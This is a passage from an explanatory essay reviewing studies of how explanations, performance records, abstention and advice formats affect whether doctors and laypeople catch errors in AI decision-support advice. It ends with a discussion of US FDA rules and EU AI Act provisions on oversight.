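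His paper proposes the approach but doesn't test it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested one version and found less underreliance than when people saw only the AI's explanation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes earlier work in which the approach improved decisions without slowing people down. These results are encouraging, but reduced underreliance doesn't show that people catch more errors. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that weighing evidence takes more effort, and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

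Software can also give a verdict and show the material behind it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked claims from fact-checking websites. They saw an AI's verdict and its level of certainty, and could open the two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

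People said the documents were their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the documents. A fluent summary may therefore make the people who trust the AI most less likely to check the evidence that could show them a mistake.

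The documents were one click away, and each person had up to five minutes per claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people opened external links to sources only 22–28% of the time. People can also find a document useful without judging it well, like the physicians who accepted CORA's wrong answers after seeing apparent support in its citations.

### Contrasts and what-ifs

An explanation can address the answer a person was likely to give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The ordinary explanation listed the AI's reasons for choosing pilates. The contrastive explanation said that many people would choose resistance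 training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates would do more for flexibility. A model trained on laypeople's choices predicted the likely answer.

In a later test without AI, people who had read contrastive explanations chose the best exercise 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had read ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had no AI at any stage. They had learned something about exercise, at least in the short term, but they accepted 58% of wrong suggestions, the same as people given ordinary explanations. Another group chose first and then read an explanation contrasting the AI's suggestion with their own answer. They accepted 59% of wrong suggestions, possibly because an argument against their own choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

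The experiment may understate how much contrasts can help, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was also wrong, and usually worse. A doctor's likely answer will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong, and a contrast would then show the right answer.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the AI to give a different output. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested such explanations with seven therapists, who had an average of almost 13 years' experience, and ten laypeople. Participants assessed stroke patients' exercises from videos, first alone and then with an AI assessment. The AI always highlighted the features of the movement that mattered most to its assessment, and in half of the cases it also gave counterfactual explanations. Five of every eight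 AI assessments were deliberately wrong.

With counterfactuals, the therapists accepted 11 fewer of the 35 wrong assessments and 6 fewer of the 21 right ones. Acceptance fell by 31 percentage points for wrong advice and 29 points for right advice, so the therapists seem to have become warier of all the advice. Lee and Chew express these changes as 19% and 10% of all 56 decisions, which makes the benefit look nearly twice as large as the harm because the therapists saw more wrong assessments than right ones. If the AI had been right in 80% of cases, the same drops in acceptance rates would have prevented about 6 errors per 100 cases and caused about 23.

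The laypeople's results look better. They accepted 28 fewer of 50 wrong assessments (a fall of 56 percentage points) and 4 fewer of 30 right ones (13 points). But both groups were very small, and both rated the counterfactual version less useful and more frustrating.

Counterfactuals can also make people rely on AI more. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on the AI more when counterfactuals gave a range of values than when they had no explanation, but this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) showed users arguments against the recommendation only when their trust was high, with a threshold of 8 out of 10. Overreliance fell and accuracy improved in almost all settings. This approach spares sceptical users the counterarguments, but it requires an estimate of each user's trust.

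### The system's record, and its silence

A doctor who can't judge the reasons for a recommendation may still be able to judge the system's record. If software is right for 90% of all patients but only 60% of those with kidney disease, a doctor treating someone with kidney disease should use the 60% figure. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Showing people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Their decisions improved even though they did not report understanding the system better. The researchers offer the results as guidance for clinical software, though the software may have few similar cases to report for patients with rare combinations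 of illnesses.

Software can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would be right in 80 of 100 cases, and it withholds advice in 20 cases, 10 of which it would have got wrong. Of its 80 remaining recommendations, 70 are right, so the share of wrong advice falls from 20% to 12.5%. The doctor has fewer errors to catch, but she must handle the other 20 cases without advice.

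When an AI sometimes gives no advice, people may also treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people making eight financial decisions. For roughly half of them, the AI gave no advice on two decisions. Everyone received advice on the final two decisions. People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted that advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes given none, and 38.2% if it had always advised. The others accepted it slightly less often if the AI had sometimes given none, at 68.1% compared with 73.4%.

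The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI was sometimes silent. Their acceptance of advice did not rise much over the session, while it fell among experts who received advice every time. Doctors tired of constant alerts might respond similarly. But all the advice was right, so we can't tell from the experiment whether occasional silence makes people better or worse at rejecting wrong advice. The researchers also chose the silent cases at random, whereas real software would stay silent when its advice was doubtful.

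### One treatment, several options or a warning

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors). In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of AI advice affects these choices.

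Their model finds the 100 most similar patients in hospital records, calculates what share died in hospital after each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest share. In the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations looked better overall than their doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

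The researchers then wrote up six complex cases based on real patients and recruited 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician judged four to six cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatments. Without seeing the AI's advice, five sepsis experts had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The highest-rated treatments for each case counted as optimal.

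The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also judged one case without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
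| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid (P = 0.002). None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came fairly close to doing so (P = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI helped. In the originally planned analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, the advantage of the single recommendation over the options to avoid was only just significant (P = 0.049).

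Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for physicians' own judgment. Physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when unaided. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so they did not do better by accepting good advice and rejecting bad.

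The difference was in how often physicians chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away from the AI's plan. For example, if the AI recommended stopping fluids and withdrawing all vasopressors, a physician might stop the fluids but keep one vasopressor. When the advice was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% when unaided (P = 0.09). When it was good, they did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% when unaided. Sivaraman and colleagues call this choice advice adaptation. A study that recorded only whether physicians followed the advice would have counted it as refusal.

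Adaptation worked because the best treatment was often similar to the one the AI recommended. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a similar treatment were far more likely to make an optimal choice than those who chose a less similar one. If the advice had been based on a completely wrong assessment of the illness, choosing a treatment closer to it could have made matters worse.

The other kinds of advice were less encouraging. Physicians given options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% when unaided, with no significant difference between good and poor advice. When the AI warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the warning. Some physicians found conflicting options frustrating, and 23 of those given warnings wanted to know what to do instead. Seven physicians wrote that the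 AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

The adaptation explanation is less secure than the main comparison. The researchers added that analysis after collecting the data, and the contrast between good and poor advice rests on only six cases. The experts also disagreed so widely about 28 of the 88 treatments they rated that they had to discuss them. The only explanation given with the single recommendation was a brief note that it was based on outcomes for 100 similar patients, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a fuller one.

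### What it costs to keep people alert

| Method | Compared with | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps, laypeople | Immediate explanation | Acceptance fell from 64% to 48% | Right choices fell from about 72% to 67% |
| Contrast with a likely answer, laypeople | Ordinary explanation | Acceptance stayed at 58% | Not reported separately |
| Counterfactuals, therapists | Highlighted features | Acceptance fell by 31 points | Acceptance fell by 29 points |
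| Counterfactuals, laypeople | Highlighted features | Acceptance fell by 56 points | Acceptance fell by 13 points |
| Occasional silence, self-rated experts | Constant advice | Not tested | Acceptance rose from 38.2% to 53.3% |
| Occasional silence, other laypeople | Constant advice | Not tested | Acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1% |

Whether a forcing step is worthwhile depends on how accurate the software is. In the meal experiment, people using forcing steps made about 19 more right choices per 100 pieces of wrong advice, and about 5 fewer per 100 pieces of right advice. If the same rates held for software that was right 95% of the time, forcing steps would add about 1 right choice in every 100 cases and lose almost 5. They would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did at least five times as much harm as refusing right advice. That is plausible when the choice involves a dangerous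 drug, but not when it is between two similar creams.

The therapists also took longer with counterfactuals, 70 seconds per decision compared with 49 without them. An extra 21 seconds is a small part of a ten-minute appointment, but a doctor handling 100 recommendations a day would spend an extra 35 minutes on them. She might also start clicking through a forcing step without thinking, and a 15-minute experiment is too short to show this.

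These drawbacks are a reason to use forcing steps selectively, for example when the software has a poor record on similar patients or a mistake would be severe. For complex sepsis cases, Sivaraman and colleagues suggest flagging the complexity and showing the direct recommendation first, with further options for physicians who want them.

### Reviewable reasons in US law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. Developers can sell exempt software without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

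- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

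The first condition rules out software that diagnoses from skin photographs or brain scans, but a program that recommends mirtazapine from a written record could qualify.

The FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that professionals be given a plain-language account of the software to support such a review. The account should cover the software's purpose, its intended patients, the information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in validation. The guidance also recommends that the software point out any relevant patient information that is missing. The FDA has taken the view that urgent decisions leave too little time for this kind of review.

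In its 2022 guidance, the FDA favoured lists of options over a single recommendation, partly because it was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It relaxed this position in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The sepsis experiment somewhat supports this change, because physicians did no better with a list than with a single recommendation.

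Neither the law nor the guidance requires a developer to show that doctors catch errors when they review the reasons. A one-sided paragraph about poor sleep and lost weight might well satisfy a reader who wants to know the basis for recommending mirtazapine. Software that counts as a device can face a more relevant test, which exempt software doesn't have to pass. For some programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, the FDA expects a study of how well doctors read the images with and without the software. But doctors' average accuracy can improve even while they accept more of the software's errors.

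### Oversight and explanation in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale.

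Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only the uses listed in one annex to the Act, which include emergency triage but not most diagnostic software, which is high-risk under a different provision. A patient whose doctor accepted an AI system's wrong prescription would therefore usually have no right to an explanation. Even where the right applies, the explanation comes too late to help the doctor catch the error.

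Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 was also due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on rules for classifying high-risk systems, which the agreement also postpones, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027. The European Commission has separately proposed exempting medical devices from the direct application of the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14.

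Article 14 goes further than the US exemption because it requires oversight to be effective and names automation bias as a danger. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that a doctor must catch, or prescribe an experiment to measure how many they do catch. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight that misses most errors isn't effective, and ask the developer for evidence.

An official can check fairly quickly whether software comes with reasons. Testing whether doctors catch its errors would be expensive, because it takes thousands of decisions if the software is rarely wrong. For software that is right 95% of the time, the test needs 7,000 decisions per group. Planting errors in half of the test cases would cut that to about 700, but could make doctors more watchful than they are at work.
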